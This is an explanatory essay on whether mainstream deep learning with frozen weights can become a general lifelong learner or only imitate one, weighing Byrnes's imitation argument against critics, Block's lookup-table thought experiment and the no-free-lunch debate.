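# Can mainstream deep learning produce a general learner, or only an imitation of one?

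## What are general learning and the mainstream deep-learning method?

Deep learning is a way of building software that acquires its abilities from examples, without anyone writing down the rules. Nearly all of today's leading AI systems, including the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are built this way. They write, translate, program and do mathematics, often at the level of an expert. Human experts reached that level by learning and can go on to learn something else, but researchers disagree about whether these programs can too. Some expect the present method, given more data and computing power, to produce a system that can take up an unfamiliar field as a person can and add to it over the years. Others think it produces only an imitation, a program that reproduces what people have already learned but cannot build on it.

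### How a network learns

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called *weights*. It consists of simple units arranged in layers and named neurons after the brain cells that loosely inspired them. Each neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds up the results, applies a simple fixed function to the sum and passes the answer on. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey by more than a hundred experts, the first layers of an image-recognition network may come to detect edges and basic shapes, which deeper layers combine into faces or objects. The edge detectors emerge during training, without any programmer writing them, and exist only as patterns of values in the weights.

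At the start the weights are random and the output is useless. Training needs a single number, the *loss*, that measures how wrong the output is. For each weight, calculus then gives a slope: how fast the loss would rise or fall if that one weight went up a little. *Gradient descent* moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

new weight = old weight − η × slope

where η, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. Take a network with one weight, *w*, by which it multiplies its input, and suppose that for an input of 2 the right answer is 6. If *w* starts at 1, the network outputs 2, and the loss (here the squared error) is 16. The slope at that point is −16. With η = 0.1 the weight moves to 2.6, the output to 5.2 and the loss to 0.64. One more step brings the weight to 2.92, close to the correct value of 3. A real training run does this for billions of weights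 at once, over an enormous number of examples. What remains at the end is a long list of numbers, and whatever the network has learned is in them.

The first and largest stage of training a language model is *pretraining*. The model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. If the text is "The capital of Australia is" and the model gave "Canberra" a probability of 1%, the loss is 4.6; at 50%, the loss would be 0.7. Gradient descent then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, and the process repeats with more text. GPT-3, which OpenAI described in 2020, has 175 billion weights and was trained on 300 billion tokens, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Leading models now train on trillions. Knowledge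 of spelling, grammar, facts and how arguments usually proceed helps predict the next token, so training builds a good deal of it into the weights.

Pretraining is a form of *imitation learning*, which means training a model to reproduce the recorded behaviour of others. The correct answer at every step is whatever the writer wrote, so the sceptics' charge of imitation is accurate for this stage.

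Two further kinds of training follow pretraining. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues gradient descent on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to users' requests, so the model is still learning by imitation. In *reinforcement learning*, the model produces an output and receives a score for it, and the weights change so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. The score may come from human preferences or from an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is right or a piece of code runs properly. With an automatic check, the model can be rewarded for a solution that nobody has ever written out. Developers also use this stage to train models to produce a chain of thought, which is written reasoning that comes before the answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* attributes a growing share of the progress since January 2025 to such later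 training and to extra computation at the time of use. A 2026 model is therefore much more than a next-word predictor of the 2020 kind, and an argument that applies only to pretraining may not apply to it.

### The model in use

The model stops learning when training ends. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual cycle as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. A *frozen model* can hold millions of conversations without any change to its weights. Developers may collect users' reactions and fine-tune a new version on them, but they do this separately and release the result as an update.

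One reason for freezing a model is that a network stores everything it has learned in the same weights, so gradient descent on new material tends to overwrite the old. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and they first saw it in tiny networks more than 35 years ago, according to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer. Freezing also keeps safety tests valid. The effects of training a model to refuse dangerous requests are stored in the same weights as everything else, so a model that kept changing could lose them after testing. People with bad intentions could also easily train such a model to be racist, as Transformer points out.

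The text that the model reads does change in use. The *context window* is the amount of text the model can use at once, including the user's prompt, any documents, and the model's own reasoning so far. GPT-3's window held 2,048 tokens, or a few pages. By early 2026, several models had windows of one or two million tokens, enough for a shelf of novels. The model can no longer use text that drops out of the window unless another program has saved it.

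When a chatbot seems to remember something from an earlier conversation, another program has usually stored it. This software, which developers call scaffolding or a *harness*, gives the model tools, stores its notes in files and selects what it receives at each step. When a chatbot recalls a user's name from last month, for example, the harness has looked the name up and put it back into the context window. Transformer compares the model to the hero of the film *Memento*, who cannot form new memories and tattoos clues on his body.

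The choice of harness can greatly affect a model's score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports results for one model in two harnesses, on a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. At its highest reasoning setting, Astra scored 62.7% with a harness that carried forward only the notes the model chose to keep, and 98.6% with one that preserved its earlier reasoning between requests and condensed long histories. The second harness improved the memory without changing the model's weights, so a test score reflects the model and the harness together.

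The present dispute began with *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). Before then, fitting a language model to a new task usually meant fine-tuning it on thousands of examples or more. Brown and colleagues instead put worked examples, typically 10 to 100, into GPT-3's context window and changed none of its weights. On most tasks, performance improved with more examples, and larger models gained more from them. GPT-3 could strip stray symbols out of a word after a few demonstrations, or use an unfamiliar word in a sentence after being given one definition. Brown and colleagues called this *in-context learning*, but noted in a footnote that their terms leave open whether the model learns a new task from scratch or recognises a pattern from its training. Much of the argument since then has been about that question.

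### Two standards for general learning

ARC Prize, the foundation behind the games just mentioned, defines artificial general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, regardless of how many skills the system already has. It rejects the popular definition, a system that can do most economically valuable work, arguing that developers can produce skill with enough training data. If a program that has studied ten million games of chess plays as well as a child who has played two hundred, the child is much the better learner by this standard.

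Whether a model learns "efficiently" depends on when we start counting the data it learns from. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, raised this problem in a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He conceded that models train on trillions of words, far more than any human sees. But he argued that a brain starts with structure from evolution, whereas a network starts from random numbers, so pretraining belongs somewhere between evolution and an individual's learning. Models are clearly less efficient than people if we count from random weights, but the question is open if we count only what they learn after pretraining.

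Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher and one of the more precise sceptics, starts from examples of learning over a long period: the human brain across a lifetime, and programs such as AlphaZero, which became expert at board games by playing against itself. He finds that these learners share three features. They gain knowledge as well as information, their capacity for learning is open-ended, and they can discover things that nobody has shown them.

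Byrnes uses "knowledge" to mean new concepts that a person can think with without looking them up. He complains that the usual discussion of memory in AI is mostly about information that could be kept in a notebook. For example, a woman of twenty might take a job in a laboratory for plant diseases, knowing nothing about them. In her first week she learns which orchards have reported blight, where the sample bags go, and how her supervisor likes the forms filled in, all of which she could write in a notebook. Two years later, she has concepts that let her look at a leaf and see an infection at a certain stage, where she used to see a brown spot. After twenty years, other laboratories send her the cases they cannot explain.

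Her open-ended capacity shows in how earlier learning makes later learning possible. The genetics she learns in her third year lets her understand in her sixth how outbreaks spread, and that gives her a use for statistics she could not have followed at the start. She never reaches a point where she can learn no more. In her fifteenth year, she works out that a disease everyone treats as one is in fact two, carried by different insects. She could not have learned this by imitation, because no teacher could have shown it to her and no textbook contained it.

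Nearly everyone meets the third mark if small discoveries count, such as a parent working out what calms their own baby or a mechanic finding the trick to one particular old engine. If it required scientific discovery, most people would fail it. Byrnes appeals to the species as much as to the individual, pointing out that humans invented language, mathematics and science with no one to copy from. A fair comparison with the species would use a large group of models working for a long time, and a single model in a single conversation would be weak evidence.

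ARC Prize's standard is easy to test, since an examiner can give a person and a program the same new game and count their moves. Byrnes's criteria concern learning that accumulates over years. A system could learn a new game as quickly as any human and still be unable to build on what it learned years earlier. *General learning*, which requires both, is the ability to acquire new skills and concepts in any domain a person could master, about as efficiently as a person, and to build further learning on them.

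### Where the mainstream method ends

Defenders of the present method think that training on a broad enough range of tasks gives a model abilities that carry over to new ones, and that a long context window can let it learn what else it needs on the job. Amodei told Patel that these two things "within the existing paradigm" may be enough to produce what he calls a country of geniuses in a data centre, though he did not claim to know this. He described in-context learning as like human learning on the job, but somewhat weaker and shorter-term. Sceptics such as Byrnes answer that years of learning change the learner itself, and that a network with frozen weights cannot reproduce that change by processing a long text in its context window. Both sides can accept that current models are very capable, but they disagree about whether training has built the ability to keep learning into the weights.

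Much of the disagreement is about what counts as the mainstream method. At its core, developers train a large network to predict text and other data, refine it with human examples and reinforcement learning, and deploy it with fixed weights. More data, bigger networks, longer contexts, more reinforcement learning and better harnesses don't change these core steps, so if one of them produces a general learner, the mainstream method has succeeded. Releasing a new version every few months is already ordinary practice, so success that way would count too, but much of the credit for the learning would belong to the engineers who choose what the next version trains on.

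People disagree about whether a model that keeps updating its weights while in use still counts as mainstream deep learning. A defender may say it does, because the network and gradient descent are the same and only the timing of the training has changed. A sceptic would object that frozen weights were the central feature of the method being criticised. Byrnes accepts that a system that kept turning its own experience into training data, and kept updating its weights on it, would be a continual learner in his sense. He doubts that language models would get far that way, but that is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

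New learning rules go further. In Google's Titans design, described in Transformer, a small memory module beside the main network updates its own weights whenever something surprising happens, while the main network stays frozen. This is clearly deep learning, but whether it is the *mainstream* method is less clear, and people draw the line in different places. According to Scott Alexander's *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten (2026), Yann LeCun expects general intelligence to come from deep learning but not from language models, while Gary Marcus, another of the field's best-known critics, expects it to need deep learning combined with something else. Alexander asks how large a change people mean by a new paradigm, since the field has already taken several large steps, from the first neural networks to the chain of thought, and the next one need not take decades.

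Without a fixed definition of the mainstream method, both sides could cite the same event as support. If a system became a general learner only after its developers let its weights change during use, that would be a success for deep learning but also evidence against the claim that models with frozen weights are enough.

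## What separates imitating a learner from being one?

People who agree on what the mainstream method is can still mean different things when they call an AI system a mere imitation of a learner. They may mean that it works in the wrong way inside (*process*), that it fails beyond what it was trained on (*reach*), or that it needs far more experience than a person would (*efficiency*). A system can have one of these faults without the others.

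### Process, reach and efficiency

A program could learn by trying out other programs. Given examples that pair 1 with 1, 2 with 4 and 3 with 9, it would run every possible program, shortest first, until it found one that gave those answers. It would probably find squaring, and would then answer 2,500 for 50, which was not among its examples. The same search would work for any rule that a computer can follow.

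It uses data very efficiently, since three examples were enough, but its search may take impractically long. A 100-bit program holds only as much data as a dozen letters of text, yet there are about 10³⁰ such programs. Trying them all at a billion per second would take about 40 trillion years, roughly three thousand times the age of the universe.

It is harder to say whether the process is the right one. The program does find rules that its makers never wrote down. But it tackles its thousandth problem exactly as it tackled its first, keeping no concepts from the earlier ones. Anyone who thinks that learning means building on earlier learning will deny that it learns at all. The game-playing program AlphaZero does better by that standard, because its weights improve with play and it finds strategies that no one has shown it. But its reach is narrow, since its skill at chess doesn't help it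 learn grammar.

General learning, as defined earlier, requires reach, efficiency and the ability to build on what one has learned. The definition puts no direct condition on the inner process, which some philosophers would call a mistake.

### A machine that only looks things up

The best-known argument that process matters comes from the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981). Block was arguing against the idea behind the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. He first made the idea as strong as he could by removing the judge, who might be gullible or prejudiced, and defining conversational intelligence as the capacity to give sensible replies to any sequence of remarks. Then he described a machine that has this capacity but, he argued, no intelligence.

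The number of conversations that people could type in an hour is enormous but finite. Suppose programmers with unlimited time and money list all those in which one party's contributions are sensible, perhaps by working out what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and store the list on a machine's tape. When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. When the interrogator replies, the machine picks a conversation that begins with those three sentences and types the fourth. It can continue this way for the full hour. Block concluded that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", and that all the intelligence it exhibits is that of its programmers.

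A simple test of learning would not expose the machine either. The interrogator could spend half an hour teaching it an invented card game and then play a few hands. The list includes that conversation too, so the machine would seem to learn the game, although only its place on the tape would have changed.

Block concluded that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how it comes about. He compared his machine to a man called Jones who plays brilliant chess against two grandmasters at once. Jones copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other's board, so the grandmasters are playing each other. We stop admiring Jones when we find this out, and Block thought we should stop admiring the machine too, because it also only repeats someone else's performance.

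Block's argument allows for intelligent machines. He expected that an intelligent machine, if anyone built one, would have mechanisms for learning and solving problems, and he thought its intelligence would then be its own, just as ours is our own whatever our parents did to produce it. His distinction doesn't quickly settle the case of a neural network. Training a network is quite unlike compiling a list of replies, because gradient descent is a mechanism for learning. But a frozen model is the product of that mechanism, and it is still an open question whether the model itself contains a mechanism for learning or only the results.

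Nobody could build Block's machine, as his own figures show. If there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words, and an hour's conversation takes a hundred of them, the list has 10¹⁵⁰⁰ entries, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replied that he needed only a logical possibility, because he was attacking a claim about what intelligence *is*. That seems right, but a machine that is only logically possible is a poor reason to suspect that any actual system works the same way. Even a network with hundreds of billions of weights can't hold a full list of conversations, so if it replies sensibly to most of what people type, it must be using a method that needs less storage.

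*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) turns this economy into a measure. Its "intelligence density" divides the logarithm of the number of cases a system handles by the number of bits needed to store the system. For a table with *m* entries of *b* bits each, that gives

density = log₂ *m* / (*m* × *b*)

which shrinks towards zero as the table grows. A table with a reply to every possible 100-word text, over a vocabulary of 10,000 words, would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries and a density of roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰. A short program for long multiplication, by contrast, handles ever larger numbers without getting any longer.

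Block had already answered a proposal of this kind. The AI pioneers Allen Newell and Herbert Simon held that the task of intelligence is to avoid an exponential explosion of search, so one could add a condition to the definition that rules out explosive methods. Block pointed out that anyone who adds this condition has accepted his conclusion that intelligence depends on what goes on inside a system. The same is true of anyone who counts the bits in a system, but that measure replaces a vague demand for the right process with something that comes in degrees. *Representation in large language models* (2025) examines whether language models work as lookup tables, and notes evidence that large networks can store individual training examples alongside more general patterns. Real models need a scale of this kind because they may be part table and part procedure. We can find out which part is answering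 by asking a question that the table would not cover, such as 13 × 12 when a multiplication table stops at 12 × 12.

### When a copy has the ability

Functionalism is the view that a mental state is defined by its causes and effects. According to Block, some functionalists go further and hold that inner differences don't matter to intelligence if they could never affect behaviour. He quotes the philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought that a robot that behaves in all essential ways like a speaker of a language has as good a claim to know the language as a human speaker does.

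The same reply can be made about learning. A device that gives the right total for every pair of numbers, including pairs no one has ever tried, is adding. On this view, learning is like addition in that it doesn't depend on origin, whereas a perfect copy of a banknote is still a forgery because it comes from the wrong place. A system that could enter any field open to a person and master it about as quickly would therefore be able to learn, however it acquired that ability.

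Block and the functionalists disagree less than they seem to. Block imagined Martians who trade with us and write for our journals but process information quite differently, and he called it "crude human chauvinism" to deny that they are intelligent. He claimed only that at least one kind of process disqualifies a system from being intelligent. The two sides disagree about the giant table, which succeeds on every input because its programmers foresaw every input. The developers of a real system have not foreseen everything, so its success on cases far from anything in its training is good evidence that it isn't a table. Jones, too, would be found out if he had to play a third player with no other board to copy from. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, goes further and argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its inner process, shows its lack of intelligence.

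Other writers still put structure first. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) lists twenty-three candidate structural requirements for general intelligence and argues that rising benchmark scores are no evidence that a system meets them. Yet he also attaches five predictions to his theory, each with a family of benchmarks and a result that would refute it. Combining the two kinds of evidence this way seems right, because knowing how a system works helps us predict where it will start to fail, and tests on new problems then show whether the prediction was correct.

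### Performance and competence

Tests on new problems can mislead too. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) borrows a distinction from Noam Chomsky's linguistics between *competence*, which is what a system knows or can do, and *performance*, which is how it behaves when tested. Babies drop their toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which objects float in mid-air, as if surprised. They have the knowledge but lack the motor control to show it. In chimpanzees, a fairer test of language still found a difference from humans. Since a chimpanzee's throat may be unsuited to speech, researchers raised one, Nim Chimpsky, among people who taught him sign language. He learned some words and short phrases but never the grammar, which makes it safer to conclude that he lacked the capacity.

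Firestone proposes three ways to make comparisons between people and machines equally fair, all taken from experiments on computer vision:

- **Limit the machine as people are limited.** Tiny changes to a picture, invisible to us, can make a network mistake a cat for a dog. When researchers required the changes to work on networks that saw the picture through a model of the human retina, the altered cats began to look like dogs to people as well.
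- **Limit people as the machine is limited.** Networks labelled certain patterns of visual noise "crossword puzzle", which seems crazy until one learns that they had to choose from a fixed list of labels. People who had to choose from such labels agreed with the networks more often than chance would predict.
- **Fit the task to each.** People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch shrinks past a certain size, and then they suddenly fail. Networks seemed to decline gradually, but only because the experimenters had chosen the patches to suit people. With patches chosen to suit the networks, they failed just as suddenly.

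One difference between people and networks survived all this. In 2018, researchers trained nine image-recognition networks to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, and all nine stayed at or near chance. People learned one such problem from six examples, while the best network was still at chance after a million. The result covers one kind of network from that time and is weak evidence about the models of 2026, but it is a good example of a failure that can't be blamed on the test.

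The distinction between competence and performance matters because a system may have an ability and still fail for a superficial reason, or may succeed without the ability, for instance because the answers were in its training data. It is hard to decide which limits are superficial. GPT-6 Astra did far better on unfamiliar games with a harness that preserved its earlier reasoning, so much of its failure with the simpler harness came from how that harness handled memory. For a short game, it seems fair to treat lost notes as a constraint on performance, like a baby's clumsy hands. That excuse is much weaker for learning over years, because keeping and using what one has learned is a large part of that competence.

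### Are people general learners?

Some researchers reject the comparison with people because, they argue, people aren't general learners either. They often cite the *no-free-lunch theorem*.

Suppose a learner knows which of nine mushrooms are poisonous and must judge a tenth. For every possible world in which the tenth is poisonous, there is an otherwise identical one in which it is safe. If all these worlds are equally likely, no method of learning from the first nine can predict the tenth better than a coin toss. David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved in the 1990s that, in general, every learner gets exactly 50% of unseen cases right when averaged over all possible problems with two answers.

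The theorem does imply that every procedure that learns from data alone must have an *inductive bias*, a built-in preference for some conclusions over others. In *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2022) accept this but deny that all learning methods are therefore equally unjustified.

The theorem also does not imply that each field needs its own specialised learner. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) show in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the theorem's average over all problems is almost entirely an average over noise, in which there is nothing to learn. The Kolmogorov complexity of some data is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A million repetitions of "01" have a low complexity, whereas a typical run of a million coin tosses has no description much shorter than itself. Nearly all possible data are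 like the coin tosses. Fewer than one string in half a million can be shortened by even twenty bits. But the data that people care about are highly compressible, and a learner that prefers simple patterns can do well on many sorts of them.

Goldblum and colleagues found such a preference in neural networks. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertisement clicks into images, and networks designed for vision still learned to predict the answers, although the images looked like nothing in nature. GPT-3 strongly favoured simple number sequences over complicated ones, and even language models with random weights had some of this bias. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, had already argued on theoretical grounds that a bias towards simplicity could let one algorithm succeed in every domain with structure to find. The imaginary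 program that tries short programs first has exactly this bias, but it takes too long to run.

The theorem applies to brains too, so it can't distinguish people from networks. General learning concerns domains that a person could master, which are a tiny, orderly subset of all possible problems.

In December 2025, Yann LeCun and Demis Hassabis argued publicly about whether human intelligence is general. The Decoder, in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, reports that LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, told a podcast that human intelligence is highly specialised: "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion." He said people "suck" at chess, for example, because they lack the memory to search through many lines of play. Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with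 universal intelligence. He accepted that any finite system must specialise to some extent, but argued that brains and AI foundation models are both approximate Turing machines (idealised general-purpose computers), and so can in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He found it more remarkable that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and gathering, had invented chess at all.

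Two months later, LeCun and three co-authors made the case at length in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They argue that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards. In reply to Hassabis, they say that even if brains are approximately Turing-complete, which they doubt, finite time, memory and attention limit people to a small fraction of possible problems. They add that we feel general because we don't notice the problems we can't handle.

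Goldfeder and colleagues have the stronger argument here, because being able to learn anything computable in theory is a very weak distinction. The hopelessly slow program-searcher can do it too. But the no-free-lunch theorem isn't enough to support their own conclusion that specialists will beat generalists. They also cite AlphaFold, the protein-folding system, and the tendency of tasks to interfere when one network trains on several. Goldblum and colleagues cite the opposite trend, that one type of network has replaced the specialised methods once used for vision, language and much else. Even if a specialist always wins at its own task, a generalist could still be better at learning a new one. Hassabis's remark about inventing chess supports this, because evolution can hardly have tuned anyone for chess or calculus.

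The disagreement is smaller in practice than the insults suggest. Goldfeder and colleagues would replace general intelligence with *superhuman adaptable intelligence*: the ability to adapt to outperform people at any task people can do, and to adapt to useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly a system learns new skills. This goal is more demanding than general learning but similar in kind. They also set aside the objection that a machine without inner experience only simulates intelligence, because no test could refute it.

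### A question that evidence can answer

Experiments can address the remaining question of how far, and how efficiently, a system learns outside what it was trained on. The answer is a set of measurements rather than a yes or no. Examiners need to estimate how far a task lies from the training data, which is hard when the data run to trillions of words. They must also count the examples, attempts and time that the system uses. To tell whether the system learned a skill from this experience or already had it, they must compare it with the same system without the experience.

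In *Can Large Language Models Simulate Human Cognition Beyond Behavioral Imitation?*, Gu, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a comparison of this sort from the papers of 217 AI researchers. They asked language models to work out how a given researcher would approach a problem in their most recent topic, and another model graded the answers from 1 to 5. Llama 3.1 scored 3.03 for matching the researcher's usual premises when it had no papers to read, 3.02 when it had the researcher's earlier papers on other topics, and 3.55 when it had papers on the same topic. Qwen 3 scored 3.51, 3.51 and 4.07. Scores for matching strategic preferences rose slightly even with the papers on other topics, from 3.15 to 3.23 for Llama. These are older models, and capturing one person's way of thinking is a much narrower task than learning a field. Still, the results show that a system can gain from experience close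 to the task while gaining almost nothing from experience further away.

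## Why might imitation fail to produce a learner?

Byrnes argued in 2026 that a system cannot become a lifelong learner by imitating one. The argument is about whether a network with fixed weights can do what a learner does by changing its weights, and it doesn't depend on any view about consciousness or understanding.

### A network that watches another network learn

Byrnes's example has two networks. The teacher is a deep Q network, a type of program from 2013 that learns Atari games by playing them. In the game Breakout, the player slides a paddle to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks. For each possible move, the network estimates how many points it will win from then on. It starts with random weights, so the estimates are worthless, and it improves them by *temporal-difference learning*, which corrects each estimate with the help of the next one. After every move, the network computes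 a target:

target = points just won + γ × best estimate for the next screen

where γ, a number slightly below 1, makes distant points count for less. Suppose the network valued a move to the left at 2 points. The ball then breaks a brick worth 1 point, and the best estimate for the next screen is 3. With γ = 0.9 the target is 3.7, so the old estimate was 1.7 too low, and gradient descent changes the weights to raise it. After a million steps of this kind the network plays well, although it had no expert to copy.

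The imitator is a transformer, the type of network used in nearly all language models. The developers train it on the whole record of the teacher's play, from the first clumsy moves onwards, to predict the next move, just as a language model is trained to predict the next token. This training doesn't use the game's score. The developers then freeze the transformer and have it play the move it predicts is most likely at each turn.

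The transformer may well have learned to play as the teacher did in the record. But if the teacher ran for another ten million moves, it would keep improving and might find tactics it had never used before. Byrnes predicts that the transformer would not improve this way, even with a context window that held all ten million moves. The only things that change in the transformer between moves are the contents of its context window and its *activations*, the temporary numbers its neurons compute each time it runs. It would have to use these to reproduce the effect of millions of changes to the teacher's weights.

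Byrnes thinks the same is true of language models and people. A model can imitate Joe as he is today, or Joe after a month of studying category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics. But it can't imitate how Joe changes during that month, at least not in a way that would carry over to years of work in a field missing from its training data.

### The imitator that could do it

*Solomonoff induction*, an idealised relative of the program-searcher described earlier, is an imaginary imitator that would succeed at producing a learner. It combines the predictions of all the programs that fit the data, giving shorter ones more weight, whereas the program-searcher stops at the first program that fits. Running it would take a computer of unlimited power.

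One of the possible programs is the deep Q network, including its rule for updating weights. Given enough of the record, the vote would settle on that program, and the imitator would keep improving as the teacher does. Byrnes's objection is therefore to the *hypothesis space*, the set of procedures that training can choose from, and not to imitation itself. For a transformer, this set contains only what a pass through its layers can compute under some setting of the weights. More data will bring training closer to the best procedure in the set, but if the set contains no full learning algorithm, that procedure can only approximate one.

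Byrnes conceded to one critic that imitation could in principle pick out the continual-learning algorithm that matches a given teacher, if engineers had already written down a family of such algorithms. In that case the engineers would have supplied the ability to learn, and imitation would only have adjusted it.

He concludes that the only practical way to know what a large learning algorithm will do over millions of steps is to run it for that many steps and actually update its weights. He adds that doing this is no longer imitation learning.

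### Four premises

The argument needs four premises:

1. The teacher improves through a very long series of weight changes, each building on the ones before.
2. A frozen imitator can keep what it learns only in its activations and its context window.
3. Activations and context cannot do the work of so many weight changes.
4. Training will not give the imitator some other way of learning that works as well.

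Premise 1's description of the teacher is certainly true of the deep Q network and AlphaZero. Byrnes extends it to people because he thinks the brain also learns by a kind of reinforcement learning. The comparison is looser for people, because nobody knows how many steps a brain takes to learn genetics or how many must happen in sequence. Still, anyone who has spent years in a field has built new ideas on ideas that were themselves new not long before.

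Premise 2 follows from the meaning of "frozen", as long as we count whatever a harness puts into the context window. It stops being true once developers let the weights change in use, through ordinary fine-tuning or a system such as Doc-to-LoRA, which turns a document directly into weight changes.

Most of the dispute is about premise 3, the claim that activations can't replace weight changes. A good argument for it starts from the fact that a transformer has a fixed number of layers. Information moves only upwards through them within one run, so what layer 7 works out about one token can't reach layer 4 for a later token. The network can do many steps in parallel, but only about as many in sequence as it has layers. If simulating one weight update takes at least one layer, a network with a hundred layers can simulate at most a hundred updates in a run, however long its context. Byrnes accepts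 that models can imitate a small number of updates this way, and that future models might match what a group of brilliant people could work out in one minute, because people don't form many new concepts in a minute either.

The limit is less severe when the learner has little to remember. One critic of Byrnes trained a small recurrent network, which passes a running memory from each step to the next, to imitate a standard strategy for choosing among slot machines that pay out at different rates. The training games lasted 50 steps, but the frozen network kept learning up to step 100. The strategy requires only a record of how often each machine has been tried and its average payout. So a frozen network can run a learning rule, at least when a few numbers hold everything the rule has learned, but a deep Q network has far more to store.

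Premise 4 may be the weakest, because a frozen model doesn't need to retrace the teacher's million updates if it can reach the same skill by a shorter route. A person can pick up Breakout in a few minutes, so one learner's long route doesn't mean that every route is long. Byrnes doubts that any realistic training process would put a general method of learning into fixed weights. Researchers have tried to do this with algorithm distillation, which trains transformers on other agents' learning histories, but he thinks the transformers learned only those agents' strategies.

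### Notes, emulation and the word "learning"

The most common reply to Byrnes is that a language model runs again after each token it writes and reads that token back, so a conclusion from the top layer can enter the bottom layer with the next token. A chain of thought of 10,000 tokens takes 10,000 runs in sequence. The model can also write itself advice, such as where to look first when a certain kind of bug comes back, and developers can use reinforcement learning to reward advice that turns out to help. *Prosaic Continual Learning* takes this idea furthest, proposing that long contexts, good summaries and detailed documentation could together function as learning on the job. It describes its scheme for training models to work this way as an untested sketch.

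Byrnes answers that the model must read its notes with the same weights it had before it wrote them. Someone who has never heard of a matrix can't follow a sentence about eigenvectors, since eigenvectors depend on matrix multiplication, which depends on matrices. A student can learn all this in a few weeks or months, and her notes make sense to her afterwards because she has changed. If she could send them to her earlier self, that self would still need weeks of study to understand them. In Byrnes's view, a frozen model is always in the position of the earlier self, and has only one forward pass to make sense of the page before it writes the next token.

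Critics reply that a model could learn to explain a new idea in whatever terms its own early layers handle best, to try several explanations, and to notice when one isn't working. The model also keeps the activations from earlier tokens, which later runs can use almost like extra weights. This helps less than it may seem to, because an early layer can use only the activations of early layers, which have had little processing. Byrnes seems right that the model has to rebuild its understanding from a shallow start in each run. But nobody has established how much a well-chosen explanation could shorten that work, so his confident claim that it could never be enough is a prediction.

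In principle, a model that reads and writes text can carry out any algorithm one step at a time, including temporal-difference learning. Byrnes grants this but thinks it doesn't matter in practice, and rough arithmetic supports him. Updating a network of a million weights in writing would take at least a million tokens, one for each new value. A million updates would take at least 10¹² tokens, or about 300 years at a hundred tokens a second. A sensible agent would instead write a short training program and run it. Byrnes would call that program a learning algorithm, since it changes weights in the ordinary way. A defender could count the model and its program as a single learner, but that learner's weights would no longer all be frozen.

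Other critics think Byrnes has defined learning too narrowly. They ask why it isn't learning when a harness stores a user's favourite colour in a database, and whether it would be if the database grew to the size of a thousand textbooks. Byrnes replies by imagining Grog, a caveman in 30,000 BC who is given a thousand textbooks and asked to invent a cheaper lidar, a sensor that measures distance with a laser. Grog can look up the safety limits for pulsed lasers, but he doesn't know what a laser is. He would need years of study before the books were useful to him, and that study is what Byrnes means by real learning. Humanity also understands far more than it did a thousand years ago, and a system for looking things up could not have produced that understanding by itself.

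General learning, as defined earlier, requires new concepts as well as stored facts, so Byrnes's standard is reasonable. His argument is weaker when he applies that standard to models' successes. One critic observed that ten years ago the same reasoning might have convinced people that a model could never do eight hours of a programmer's work, including finding its way around unfamiliar code. Byrnes replied that a person who had read two billion lines of code, which would take about a hundred years of reading day and night, could do such work without learning anything new. That may be true, but he could say something similar after any success. The claim is testable only if he says in advance what would count as learning, as he has done with a thought experiment about a textbook from an unknown field.

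### The cost of searching for a learner

The reasoning about layers and activations applies however the weights were set. One critic remarked that the limit would be the same if God had set them. Byrnes agrees that his reasoning supports the more general conclusion that *meta-learning* can't supply continual learning either. Meta-learning means training a system on many learning problems so that it gets better at learning, and Byrnes counts reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers as meta-learning.

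Byrnes argues that searching for a learning algorithm through meta-learning would take too much computation. In meta-learning, an inner loop runs a candidate that tries to learn something, and an outer loop adjusts the candidate based on how well it did. Measuring how well a candidate learns over a million steps requires running it for a million steps, so ten thousand trials would take ten billion steps. Byrnes says this is why researchers generally use such searches only to tune a handful of settings. Even comparatively ambitious searches have covered a space of about 100 bits, which is tiny compared with the source code of a learning algorithm.

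The figure of 100 bits matters if the search tries candidates one at a time. Gradient descent doesn't, which is how it can set billions of weights. An outer loop that can use gradients could also search a very large space. The length of the inner loop is a harder problem. A developer who wants to reward a model for what it has learned in a year must generate a year's worth of experience to get one score.

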